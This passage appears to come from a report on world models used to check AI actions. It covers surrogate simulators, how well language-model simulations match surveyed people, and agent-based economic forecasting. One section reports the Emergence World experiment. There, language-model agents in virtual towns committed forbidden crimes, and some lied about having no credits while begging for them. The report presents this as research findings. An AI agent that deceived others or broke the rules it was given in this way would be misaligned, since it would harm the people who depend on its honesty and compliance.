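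Smoothing leaves the simulated run exact but biases the slopes. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues (2025) compared four methods of estimating slopes on a simulated epidemic among 2,000 agents. All four were accurate when everyone could infect everyone else. When each agent had only about ten contacts, the straight-through slopes were wrong by orders of magnitude, and a more elaborate smoothing method gave slopes that shrank towards zero. Treating people as fractionally infected is a mean-field approximation, and it fails on sparse networks much as the mean-field equations do. An unbiased method, which works out what would have followed if a random draw had gone the other way, stayed accurate, but it was noisy, and the researchers gave it ten times as many samples.

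Removing the bias does not always help. The Brock and Hommes market needs no smoothing, but its exact slopes were so noisy that the network trained no better with them than with a method that used no slopes. Training improved much more when the researchers ignored the influence of earlier prices, even though this made the slopes less exact. If bad slopes lead to bad parameters, a modeller can usually find out by running the simulation and comparing its output with the data.

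### When somebody intervenes

All these methods test a model against existing data. An AI system's action is an intervention, which may create a situation not found in those data. For safety, therefore, the most important test of a surrogate is whether it predicts the effects of interventions.

Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, show how a surrogate can fail this test. Their detailed simulation places people on a grid, where each can infect the nearest neighbours, recover, and later become susceptible again. A lockdown reduces the chance of infection to zero for a few time steps. They trained three kinds of surrogate to predict how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered at each step. Each kind was trained twice, once on runs without lockdowns and once on a mixture of runs with and without them. The table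 shows how much larger the error was with the less suitable training.

| Surrogate | Trained without lockdowns, tested on a mixture | Trained on a mixture, tested without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Standard epidemic equations | 2.7 times as large | 4.2 times as large |
| Equations plus a neural network | 5.5 times as large | 1.4 times as large |
| Neural network alone | 14 times as large | 1.4 times as large |

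In one example, a lockdown reduced infections in the detailed simulation. The surrogate that combined equations with a neural network had been trained without lockdowns, and it predicted that infections would rise for a while and then return to roughly the path they would have followed without one. A government relying on this surrogate would have rejected a policy that worked in the simulation.

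The failure is more worrying because the training runs had covered chances of infection anywhere from 0 to 1, including zero. But in none of them had the chance changed partway through the run. A monitor that checked only whether each parameter value was within its usual range would have raised no alarm.

Dyer and colleagues call a surrogate interventionally consistent if it predicts the same effects of interventions as the detailed simulation. To check one intervention, a modeller applies it in the detailed simulation and adds up the results, then translates it into the surrogate's terms and runs the surrogate. An exact surrogate would give the same distribution of results as the simulation for every intervention considered. Since that is unrealistic, Dyer and colleagues train both the surrogate and the translation to minimise the average gap between the two distributions over a chosen set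 of interventions.

A low average error guarantees much less than a verifier needs. A surrogate that is exact for 999 actions and completely wrong about one has an average error of 0.1%. Earlier work on simplifying causal models used the largest error instead. Dyer and colleagues chose the average because policymakers usually care about some interventions more than others. That choice is reasonable for a health ministry with a short list of options.

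They also prove that the probability of a randomly chosen intervention having a gap of at least ε is no more than the average cross-entropy divided by ε. The gap here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. But the cross-entropy includes the simulation's own randomness as well as the surrogate's error, so it can be large even for a perfect surrogate. The best surrogate in the study had an average cross-entropy of about 1,990, so for any ε smaller than that, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

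AI planning makes the problem worse, because a planner chooses actions for their predicted results. Suppose that one in every 10,000 possible actions is harmful but wrongly rated excellent by the surrogate. A ministry that compares 20 policies will probably not encounter such an action, but an AI system that searches a million actions will find about 100 and is likely to choose one because it looks excellent. Errors that are rare among the interventions used in training can therefore still determine what the planner does.

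It is safer to use the surrogate only to shortlist actions, in line with the advice of Lamperti and colleagues on calibration. The surrogate ranks a million actions, and the full simulation checks the best twenty. The system becomes somewhat less useful if the surrogate wrongly rejects a good action. If it wrongly accepts a harmful one, the full simulation may reveal the mistake, and the developers can add that action to the surrogate's training data. This still avoids most of the computation, but any error in the simulation itself remains.

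### Predicting the outcome directly

A more radical shortcut is to skip the simulation and train a black-box model on social and economic data, or ask a language model how likely a piece of financial advice is to start a bank run. One such answer takes about as much computation as one decision by a language-model agent. Running the year-long rule-based simulation of 300 million people once takes 130 times as much.

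The rule-based run takes only minutes, so saving computation is a weak reason to replace it. The black box saves more in labour, because nobody has to write a rule for Dia, find out whom she knows or calibrate ten parameters.

If a learned model replaces the simulation, experts can no longer check the reasoning. An epidemiologist who doubts that Dia would stay at home can find that rule in an agent-based model, change it and run the model again, but a trained predictor has no explicit rule to edit. A language model can write out reasons for its forecast, but they may not correspond to the computation that produced it. A black-box simulator is a Level 1 world model on the scale by Dalrymple and colleagues, well below the audited causal models at Level 3.

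An auditor could ignore the predictor's reasoning and score its past forecasts. That record mostly covers things people have already tried, and a surrogate trained without lockdowns has the same weakness. In the experiment by Dyer and colleagues, this gap most affected the surrogate with no epidemic equations. Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check, because showing that a disaster's probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, and a forecaster's record has to come from real events. A simulation can supply that many trials, but they only show what happens in the simulation.

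In *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, Han, Li and colleagues propose learned economic world models that still represent the agents. These models would predict an economy's next state in separate steps. First, people update their beliefs, choose what to do and see their own circumstances change. Then prices and other economy-wide quantities change, followed by laws and institutions. An auditor could in principle examine each step. The steps also capture feedback, since prices result from what people do and then influence what they do next.

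Han and colleagues rank such systems on six levels. The first uses fixed rules, the second lets agents adapt their rules, and the third uses language-model agents. At the fourth level, agents develop new abilities. At the fifth, institutions change too, and at the sixth, the system keeps correcting itself against data from the real economy. They find that most existing work is at the lower levels. They hope that AI systems will eventually use these models to plan, and that researchers will use them to look for dangers such as collusion and cascading failures.

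They also warn that a system high on this scale can still be wrong about an economy that someone has changed. They describe a study of a credit market in which borrowers start using language models to write their loan applications. Suppose a lender trained its model on earlier applications, when careful writing was a sign of a reliable borrower. Once everyone's application is well written, the writing no longer helps the lender identify reliable borrowers. The lender retrains its model, and borrowers may adapt again. A predictor trained on the old applications would be wrong about the new market, however accurate it had been before.

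Han and colleagues point to a framework by their co-author Lin William Cong that deals with this problem by requiring the learned parts to fit the data the changed economy would produce. Nobody has those data before the change, so they have to come from a model of how borrowers would respond. The developers therefore still need the simulated people that the black box was supposed to replace.

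## How closely do simulated people match real people?

Modellers can give simulated people their behaviour either by writing rules or by prompting a language model to answer as a particular person would. In the six-person outbreak, for example, a rule might keep Dia at home whenever one of her contacts is ill. The modeller could base the rule on a theory of how people weigh risks, a survey of what they expect to do, or an experiment that records what they actually do, and could also check the rule against any of these. If only 40% of people in Dia's position stayed at home in the last outbreak, a rule that keeps everyone at home is wrong.

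The modeller describes Dia and her situation to a language model and asks what she would do. This can cover situations for which nobody has written a rule, such as a rumour about a new vaccine. But with no rule to inspect, the modeller can check the answers only by comparing them with what real people say or do.

### Three targets

A simulation can be tested on whether it predicts one person's answer, the distribution of answers in a group, or the effect of an experimental treatment. It can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others. Suppose half the people in a town would stay at home during an outbreak, and a warning would raise that to 70%. A simulator that tosses a coin for each resident matches the distribution without the warning, but it is wrong about half of the individuals and predicts that the warning has no effect.

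Predictions about individuals can also be scored in more than one way. Suppose three people rate how worried they are as 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. One simulator predicts 3 for everybody. Its average error is 0.67 points, or 17% of the scale's 4-point range, so its accuracy is 83%, although it cannot tell the three people apart. Another predicts 3, 4 and 5. Each prediction is one point too high, so its accuracy is 75%, but its predictions correlate perfectly with the real answers. The first simulator is better for estimating the group's average, and the second for finding out who is most worried.

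### One person's answer

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most detailed tests. The researchers recruited 1,052 US adults to match the population on age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI system spent about two hours interviewing each person aloud on their life and opinions. Participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys, games and experiments.

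When participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a standard US survey of attitudes, a second time, they gave the same answer as before to only 79.5% of them. A simulation that disagrees with someone's original answers a fifth of the time may therefore be doing no worse than that person would.

Park and colleagues have since revised the study, and its simulations now use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers withheld each answer the model had to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

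| Method of prediction | Accuracy on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% |
| Language model, given demographic details | 60.4% |
| Language model, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model, given other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Language model, given both | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers to the same question | 72.6% |
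| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats a widely quoted figure from an earlier version of the study, that simulations based on interviews were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. A ratio like this can make a weak method look good. On the current figures, the best prompted simulation scores 92% (72.8 ÷ 79.5), but giving everybody the most common answer scores 75%. Demographic details add only about one percentage point to that method's accuracy, so a language model told to be a 45-year-old woman from Ohio with a certain income and party predicts such a woman's answers barely more accurately than a guess that ignores who she is.

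The decision trees use no language model and are closer to a rule derived from survey data. They do as well as the best prompted simulation, but only on questions that other participants have already answered. The main advantage of a language model is that it can also answer new questions.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested that advantage on a wider range of questions. A digital twin is a language model that uses detailed information about one real person to answer on their behalf. Each twin in the study was GPT-4.1 with a prompt of about 128,000 characters containing one person's answers to 500 earlier questions. The researchers compared twins and people on 164 outcomes in 19 studies, including new and unpublished ones, and registered their plans in advance.

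The twins' average accuracy was 75%, against 63% for random answers. Twins that had only demographic details were about as accurate. The full information improved the correlation across people, but only to about 0.2 on average, so a twin's answers account for roughly 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same background information. It needed about 180 participants' answers to each new question to match the twins, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins are weak predictors, but much better predictions may not be possible from the information they have.

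Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from differences in their questions. A long interview reveals a lot about someone's religion, politics and family, which the General Social Survey covers, but less about how that person will rate a business idea or respond to a job advertisement. Park and colleagues found a similar limit in their economic games, where none of the prompted simulations predicted people's choices noticeably better than the average choice did, however much information the model had about each person.

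### The distribution of answers in a group

A population model can be wrong about each individual and still be useful if it gets the group right. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of answers from people in more than 130 countries and tested 45 language models on predicting how each group had answered. The questions covered opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality.

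Their score uses the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to turn one distribution into the other. If 80% of people say yes and the model predicts 70%, the distance is 10%. An even split would have been 30% away, so the model has removed two-thirds of the error and scores about 67 out of 100. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than an even split scores zero. (The benchmark divides by an average over each dataset so that evenly split questions don't cause a division by zero.)

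The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so its score is weak evidence about the best models available now. Larger models generally did better, but giving a model more time to reason did not help. The models predicted stated opinions better than choices. They did especially badly on questions about conspiracy beliefs and willingness to manipulate others, where even the best models' predictions were often less accurate than assuming an even split between the answers. This is a serious gap for a world model used in AI safety, which may need to represent people who would misuse an AI system.

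The training that makes chatbots helpful can also make them worse at simulating groups of people who disagree. A base model learns to predict text of all kinds, which rewards it for giving some probability to every view that people express. Instruction tuning then trains it to produce the answers that users want, which favours a single good answer. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this tuning. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew. For yes-or-no questions, the benefit disappeared at a split of about 76% to 24%, and tuning made predictions worse when opinion was more evenly divided.

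Centaur is an attempt to avoid this loss. Its developers trained Llama, Meta's open model, on Psych-101, a large collection of laboratory experiments in psychology. Hu and colleagues found that this preserved the variety in the base model's answers, but Centaur scored only 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. Peng and colleagues also built digital twins on Centaur and judged the results unsatisfactory, though they note that their question format or the older Llama model underneath may be the cause. Centaur's success in laboratory tasks therefore did not carry over well to surveys and other everyday decisions.

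Smaller groups are harder to simulate than whole populations. On questions where groups differ most, every model tested scored lower on SimBench when asked to simulate a specific group. Scores fell by about 10 points for groups defined by how religious their members were, but by only about 1 point for groups defined by gender.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports better results from a small model that was trained on survey data and can run on a laptop. On new questions from surveys similar to those in its training, its predictions of how groups would answer were about 4.5% away from the real distributions. A statistical model based on demographics was 5.1% away, and the national figure was 5.6% away. The improvement is modest because most groups answer much as their country does. On entirely new kinds of question, Claude Opus 5.5's predictions were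 3.3% away and the small model's were 4.7% away.

### The effect of a treatment

An AI system's action is an intervention, so a safety model depends most on the third target. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with both their participants and the simulations, then compared the effects. One experiment tested how much a person's apparent intentions affect the blame they receive. Simulations based on demographics exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Adding the interviews and surveys reduced this to 4.9.

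An error of that size matters even if a researcher only uses the simulation to plan a real experiment. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect's size. If the simulated effect is 4.9 times too large, the researcher will recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people needed.

The simulations were much better at ranking the experiments. Their effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with the real ones, although five experiments are too few to show that this holds in general. In the experiment with the smallest effect, the real treatment and control groups did not differ significantly. Simulations based on demographics and simulations based on surveys both showed significant effects, but in opposite directions.

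Simulated people who overreact can make a verifier too strict or too lenient. If simulated customers overreact to a rumour, the verifier will block some harmless advice. If simulated people overreact to a public health warning, the verifier will wrongly predict that the warning will stop an outbreak it would barely slow.

Differences in wording can also make simulated results hard to interpret. In a typical experiment, one group sees a product at £5 and another sees it at £50, with everything else the same. A language model's answer may change because the higher price suggests that the shop is expensive or the buyer is rich. The modeller then can't tell whether the simulated effect comes from the price itself or from these added assumptions. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations when the wording varied between participants, and link this to earlier evidence that language models do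 not treat such changes as arbitrary.

### Recurring faults and attempted remedies

Park and colleagues also measured how much the simulations misrepresented the population as a whole. The table shows some of the results, all from the same participants.

| Measure | Real people | Simulation from demographics | Simulation from interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
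| Average strength of correlation between pairs of answers | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

A simulation whose people vary too little can miss the people who cause a crisis. Suppose worry about a bank follows a bell curve, and customers withdraw their money if their worry is more than two standard deviations above average. Out of 10,000 real customers, about 230 would withdraw. If the simulated standard deviation is 0.70 of the real one and the threshold stays the same, only about 20 would withdraw, even though the average level of worry is correct. At 0.87, about 110 would, still less than half the real number.

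Variation also matters when people respond to one another. In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 coins and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one coin less than the other gets 20 extra. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. If every simulated player makes the same request, each could do better by changing it, so a population without variation is a poor model even of perfectly rational players.

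Simulated people also tend to be more rational than real people. In economic games, their average choices were closer than people's to the ones that would earn the most money, and the interviews and surveys did not correct this. Peng and colleagues found that twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly. Simulated people who make few mistakes are a bad guide to how real people behave in a panic or respond to a scam.

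The high correlations in the table come from stereotyping. If a language model knows that someone is conservative, it tends to give that person conservative views on everything, whereas real people's opinions are more mixed. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61% of the time. For simulations based on interviews and surveys, these figures were 64% and 73%, so they matched the person better than they matched the model's default answers.

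Adding detail about simulated people does not always make them match real people more closely. Columbia DAPLab, a research group that includes several members of Peng's team, describes a "blue-shift" in which richer descriptions of simulated people make their answers more progressive. Park and colleagues found almost no political lean when they used people's own interviews and survey answers. The source of the detail may matter as much as the amount, though neither project tested this directly.

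The most effective remedy that Park and colleagues tried was fine-tuning (training a model further on examples of the task). They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the General Social Survey to 75.2% and removed a median of 69% of the distortion in simulations based on demographics, compared with 53.5% for prompting with interviews and surveys. Fine-tuning on demographics alone removed only 28%. In the economic games, the fine-tuned models had a smaller average error than before, but they lost the variation between people because they gave nearly everyone the same answer.

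Tests can also overstate a model's ability if its training data included the results, because the model can then repeat a published effect without being able to predict a new one. New experiments are therefore much better evidence than old ones, and Peng and colleagues included unpublished studies for this reason. Hu and colleagues argue that their benchmark reduces the risk because models must predict whole distributions, but they accept that some risk remains.

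### Believable or accurate?

The tests above compare simulations with real people, but a simulation can become influential without such a comparison. In the evaluation of *Generative Agents*, 100 people read the virtual town residents' answers to interview questions, such as what they would do if their breakfast were burning, and ranked different versions of the program by how believable the answers were. This is a reasonable test for game characters, but it provides little evidence about a real town, because a reader can find an answer plausible without knowing how often people would give it.

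Researchers disagree about how much reliance on simulated people the newer comparisons justify. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argue for optimism in a 2025 position paper, *LLM social simulations are a promising research method*. According to Hu and colleagues, Anthis's group also recommends checking whether a simulation captures the full range of human answers. Hu and colleagues also hope simulation will help with tasks such as testing a policy before a trial with real people, but they warn against relying on it where errors could cause harm. Peng and colleagues write that digital twins are not yet "ready for prime time". The journal version of their study, which covers 1,784 participants, goes further, calling the twins "funhouse mirrors" of the people they represent, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

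Park and colleagues used the criticisms by Peng's team as a checklist and showed that better data reduces most of the faults. This is a substantial reply, but it supports using simulations to choose which questions to put to real people, not to guarantee safety. A researcher who then asks those questions will find the simulation's mistakes, but a verifier that relies on the simulation alone has no real answers to check it against.

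Adding more simulated people doesn't solve this. The average answers of Peng's twins differed from the real averages by about a third of a standard deviation, which is about the error you would get from asking only ten randomly chosen people. Individual differences cancel out in a large poll, but the twins share many errors because they use the same language model, so the average of a million twins could have almost no sampling error and still be wrong.

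### One town, five populations

Comparisons with surveys test one simulated person at a time, not what happens when simulated people live together for weeks. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, placed ten language-model agents in a small virtual town and ran it for 15 days. They repeated this in five separate towns with the same jobs, rules and starting resources but different language models.

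The agents could talk, trade, write, move around and vote on proposals. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception, but the program allowed agents to break them. The crime counts for the first four towns come from Angelo's (2026) Fortune report, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, and the rest come from Akkil and colleagues.

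| Language model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Regular votes with some dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | 183 | A few proposals before the town died out |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 | The most votes, with frequent disagreement |

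Agents in the peaceful Claude town were sometimes dishonest. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' claims against the town's accounts and found 18 cases where an agent begged for credits, saying it had none, while it still had some. This was more than in any other town, and a comparison of crime counts alone would not have shown it.

The agents also behaved differently when they lived with agents built on other models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Gemini agents' rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, while Claude agents, which had committed no crimes in their own town, committed three in the mixed one. These rates are uncertain because the mixed town had only two or three agents of each kind, but they suggest that a modeller cannot predict how a simulated society will behave just by testing each kind of agent separately.

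Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, which built the platform to study autonomous AI agents rather than to imitate people. They did not compare the towns with a human community. The published figures come from one run per town, although repeated runs had broadly similar outcomes. The experiment also used cheaper models rather than each company's best. It therefore cannot show which model is most like a person, or rank the companies' models in general.

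It does show how much the results can depend on the choice of language model, which a modeller might make on price. Suppose a verifier used these agents as stand-ins for the public to test whether a new payment system would lead to theft. The verifier might find no theft with the Claude agents and a great deal with the Gemini agents, even though the payment system was the same. Running several models would reveal the disagreement, but if the models share faults, such as too little variation, agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seems. The modeller may also be unable to repeat the test later, because companies withdraw old models and a replacement could give different results.

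## How well do simulated economies forecast real ones?

A simulated economy has to get the combined behaviour of its people right, because each household's spending is some firm's income. Modellers can check it against the figures for output, prices and employment that statistical agencies publish every few months. In 1974, Bergmann built an early example with workers, firms, a bank, a government and a central bank. According to the review *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), the model could fit US statistics for 1967 to 1970. But fitting known figures is much easier than forecasting, and for decades agent-based economists mostly tried to reproduce general patterns such as booms and crashes. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Poledna, Miess and colleagues describe what they believe is the first agent-based model to forecast as well as standard methods.

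### A model of everyone in Austria

The model has one simulated person for each real Austrian, about 4.7 million who are economically active and 4.1 million who are not. Active people have a job, look for one or own a firm. There are around 611,000 firms in 62 industries, and each firm makes its product from labour, machinery and other firms' goods in fixed proportions. A single bank takes deposits and lends to firms, within limits set by its own capital and each borrower's debt. The government collects taxes, pays benefits and buys goods, and a central bank sets the interest rate by a formula.

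Most of the numbers come from the census, business registers, national accounts and input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. For example, Poledna and colleagues divide Austria's total income tax by its total taxed income and charge everyone the resulting rate of 21%, although real Austrians pay higher rates on higher incomes.

Each time step is a quarter of a year:

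1. Everyone forecasts output and prices for the quarter.
2. The program draws random shocks to those forecasts and to exports, imports, government spending and the euro-area economy.
3. Firms apply for loans and look for workers. The program takes them in random order, and each picks from the available applicants.
4. Firms produce, and customers choose where to buy. They are more likely to visit a firm that is large or cheap.
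5. The program updates everyone's accounts. A firm that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt, which costs its workers their income and may leave the bank with less capacity to lend.

The forecasts in step 1 use a very simple rule, known as AR(1), which predicts a quantity from its own last value:

log Y(t+1) = α × log Y(t) + β.

Y is total output, and the agents re-estimate α and β from past data every quarter. They forecast prices in the same way. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.004, so everyone expects growth of 0.4%. A furniture maker that sold 1,000 tables last quarter plans to make 1,004 and sets its price according to expected inflation and costs. If it cannot hire enough people, it makes fewer. If customers buy elsewhere, it keeps the unsold tables and cuts production next quarter.

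When all firms plan for 0.4% growth and none runs short of workers or materials, output grows by about 0.4%. Expectations are therefore partly self-fulfilling, and they drive the model's growth over two or three years. Because everyone in the model shares the same forecast and there is only one bank, it cannot represent customers losing confidence in one bank and moving their money to another.

### Accuracy by variable and horizon

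Poledna and colleagues started the model from the state of Austria's economy in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, ran it 500 times from each quarter for up to three years, and averaged the runs. They compared the results with an AR(1) rule applied directly to each variable and with a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. Central banks commonly use DSGE models, in which households and firms understand how the economy works and make the best possible plans.

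The AR(1) rule's typical error for GDP was 0.5% after one quarter, 1.3% after a year and 2.9% after three years. The table divides each model's error by the AR(1) rule's error, so a figure below 1 means the model forecast better than the rule.

| Variable | Agent-based: 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years | DSGE: 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
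| Inflation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Household consumption | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Investment | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Interest rate | 1.04 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.48 | 3.01 | 2.80 |

Few of these differences are statistically significant. The clearest exception is the DSGE model's poor record on interest rates. The agent-based model halved the three-year error for consumption, but even that could be chance, because ten years contain only three separate three-year periods. Its three-year GDP error was also about half that of a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables, but that difference was not significant either.

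A model with millions of agents forecast Austrian GDP about as well as a one-line formula, possibly because the agents use the same formula to form the expectations that drive growth. If so, the GDP results are weak evidence of whether the rest of the model is right.

The extra detail lets the model break a forecast down by industry. After three years, its error for construction was 10% smaller than a vector autoregression's, but its error for real estate was nearly four times as large. Poledna and colleagues link failures like this to the way statisticians estimate rents and to other processes outside the model.

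Also, nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the tests used revised data and Austria's input–output tables appear four or five years late. Poledna and colleagues say they mainly wanted to know how well the model fits the Austrian economy, and they leave a test with the data available at each date to later work.

### Other countries and a much smaller model

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends this approach from Austria to 38 countries and reports smaller errors than the Austrian model, thanks to more realistic rules, more detailed data and systematic calibration. In its example for Austria from 2015 to 2018, the new model predicted consumption well, but neither model predicted investment well.

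The Bank of Canada also has a model, called CANVAS, and the Bank of Italy has a software package described in *BeforeIT.jl* (2025). An application of the Austrian model to Canada attributed post-pandemic inflation first to input costs, then to expectations of further inflation, and finally to demand from other firms as the economy reopened. This explanation is useful to a central bank, but it was produced after the event, so it does not test whether the model could have forecast the inflation.

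In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna (2026) take on the harder problem of forecasting crises, using a model of the euro area to study the 2008 crisis, the sovereign debt crisis and COVID-19. They argue that DSGE models miss crises partly because economists usually solve them by assuming that the economy stays near a steady state, which suppresses the feedback that produces a crash. An agent-based simulation keeps that feedback. But all three crises were over before the study appeared, so Hommes and Poledna knew what they needed to explain.

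Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, takes the opposite approach, using a small model in which about 2,000 simulated workers form some 340 firms. The model gets nearly all its country data from a single input–output table and uses the same behavioural rules for every country. Firms start up where they see unmet demand and close when their money runs out. Across nine years, the average error in forecasting Austria's growth for the following year was 1.22 percentage points. Jaraiz emphasises the average error of 0.42 points in five years without a crisis, slightly better than the 0.48 of a leading Austrian institute. But forecasters don't know in advance which years will be free of crises. The model also overestimated German growth by 3.7 points on average and French growth by 2.8, errors larger than most of the actual growth rates. The paper is a single-author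 draft, and so far it gives more reason to test small models than to believe that they work.

### The forecast of Britain's lockdown recession

The best-known successful forecast came during the pandemic. On 21 May 2020, a team at Oxford and other institutions released *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), which forecast that UK GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The official estimate was later put at 22.1%. The median forecast by other institutions that month was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England expected a fall of about 30%.

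*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) explains how the model worked and why it did so well. The model represents each of 55 industries by one firm and the whole population by one household, so it isn't agent-based in the sense that the Austrian model is. But both models use simple rules instead of optimal plans. Every simulated day, firms adjust their workforce, place orders, produce what their workers and stocks allow, and ration their customers if they fall short.

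The researchers first estimated what share of each industry's workers the lockdown would stop from working. They multiplied the share of staff who could not work from home by the share of the industry that was not essential. For example, if 60% of staff have to be on site and 75% of the industry is non-essential, 45% of staff cannot work. They took the fall in demand for travel, restaurants and other risky purchases from estimates based on a 2006 US government study of a hypothetical pandemic.

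The losses then spread to other industries through the input–output table. Construction buys almost half the output of the industry that makes cement and similar materials, so if building stopped completely, that industry would lose nearly half its orders even if it stayed open. Shortages spread in the other direction, from suppliers to customers. A steelworks can keep running when restaurants close, even though the steel industry buys restaurant meals, but many models assume that production falls in proportion to the scarcest input. Pichler and colleagues therefore used a survey that asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could do without for two months.

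Some large errors cancelled out in the total. The average error for an individual industry was about 14 percentage points. In the version that Pichler and colleagues later examined most closely, car production fell to 63% of its normal level, compared with a little over 20% in reality. Air transport fell to about 50% in the model and 3% in reality. The model did better on less obvious cases. One example is a group of scientific and technical services that lost a quarter of their output because other firms ordered less, though lockdown barely affected them directly.

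Luck also helped the forecast, which used the Italian government's list of essential industries even though the UK ordered far fewer closures. When the researchers later followed British law literally, most versions of the model predicted a fall 8 to 12 points too small. The Italian list worked better because many British firms, including car makers, closed without an order.

A forecast for Austria was similarly successful. In April 2020, Poledna and colleagues forecast that GDP would fall slightly more than 6% that year if the lockdown ended in mid-May, and it fell 6.6%. But the forecast did not include the lockdown Austria imposed in November, so the close match partly reflects errors that offset one another.

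In both countries the modellers knew when the shock had started and roughly which industries it had hit. The British forecast appeared more than halfway through the quarter it described. Supply links change slowly, and firms have little time to find substitutes within a few weeks, so an old table of those links was still a good guide. To forecast the 2008 financial crisis a year ahead, a model would have needed to predict the shock itself, including which lenders would fail and when others would stop trusting them.

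In the Austrian tests, when Poledna and colleagues gave their model the actual future path of exports, imports and government spending, its typical one-year error for GDP fell from about 1.3% to 0.8%. The AR(1) rule improved almost as much with the same information.

### Agents or equilibrium?

In their 2025 survey, Axtell and Farmer list forecasting among the challenges that agent-based modelling has still to overcome. They argue that these models let economists drop assumptions that mainly serve to make the mathematics solvable. People in the models can differ, use rules of thumb and deal with each other directly, and the economy need not settle into equilibrium. Axtell and Farmer credit such models with explaining why calm and turbulent periods cluster in financial markets, and with advances in the study of housing and systemic risk. They expect larger models as computers and data improve.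 They consider the method "a complement rather than a substitute" for conventional economics, and where the two compete, they want the choice to rest on evidence.

Critics reply that there are far more ways to be imperfectly rational than to be rational. In 1980, the economist Christopher Sims called this the "wilderness of bounded rationality". A modeller who can choose among many rules and parameters can reproduce almost any pattern, so a realistic-looking boom and bust is very weak evidence for the model. An equilibrium economist has less freedom, because people in the model must make the best plan they can. *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics*, a 2022 post by Economist Writing Every Day, adds that writing a theory as a program makes critics address its exact content, but that economics already had this advantage from its heavy use of mathematics.

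Poledna and colleagues accept much of this criticism, so they take parameters from public data and test the model on forecasts. This gives them less freedom to adjust numbers, but they still have to choose the rules. In their model, unemployed people receive about 36% of their previous gross wage, in line with Austrian law, while in Jaraiz's model they receive 80% of their last wage in every country. Both models produce reasonable forecasts for Austria in ordinary years, so forecasts of total output are a poor way to tell which rules are right.

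The treatment of expectations is harder to defend. If the government announced that it would raise sales tax by five percentage points next January, many people would buy a car or a washing machine in December. Households in an equilibrium model can do the same, because they know the announced policy and plan ahead. Households that forecast with an AR(1) rule look only at past output and prices, so they would not react until the tax had changed those figures. People change their behaviour when policy changes, a general problem that economists call the Lucas critique. An AI system's public announcement could have the same effect as the government's.

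Equilibrium models have weaknesses too, such as assuming that households understand the whole economy. Economists have added people who learn, differ in wealth or face limits on borrowing, which makes these models more like agent-based ones. Poledna and colleagues say their DSGE model could be improved in all these ways, so their comparison does not show how well the best equilibrium model could forecast.

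### What language-model agents have added

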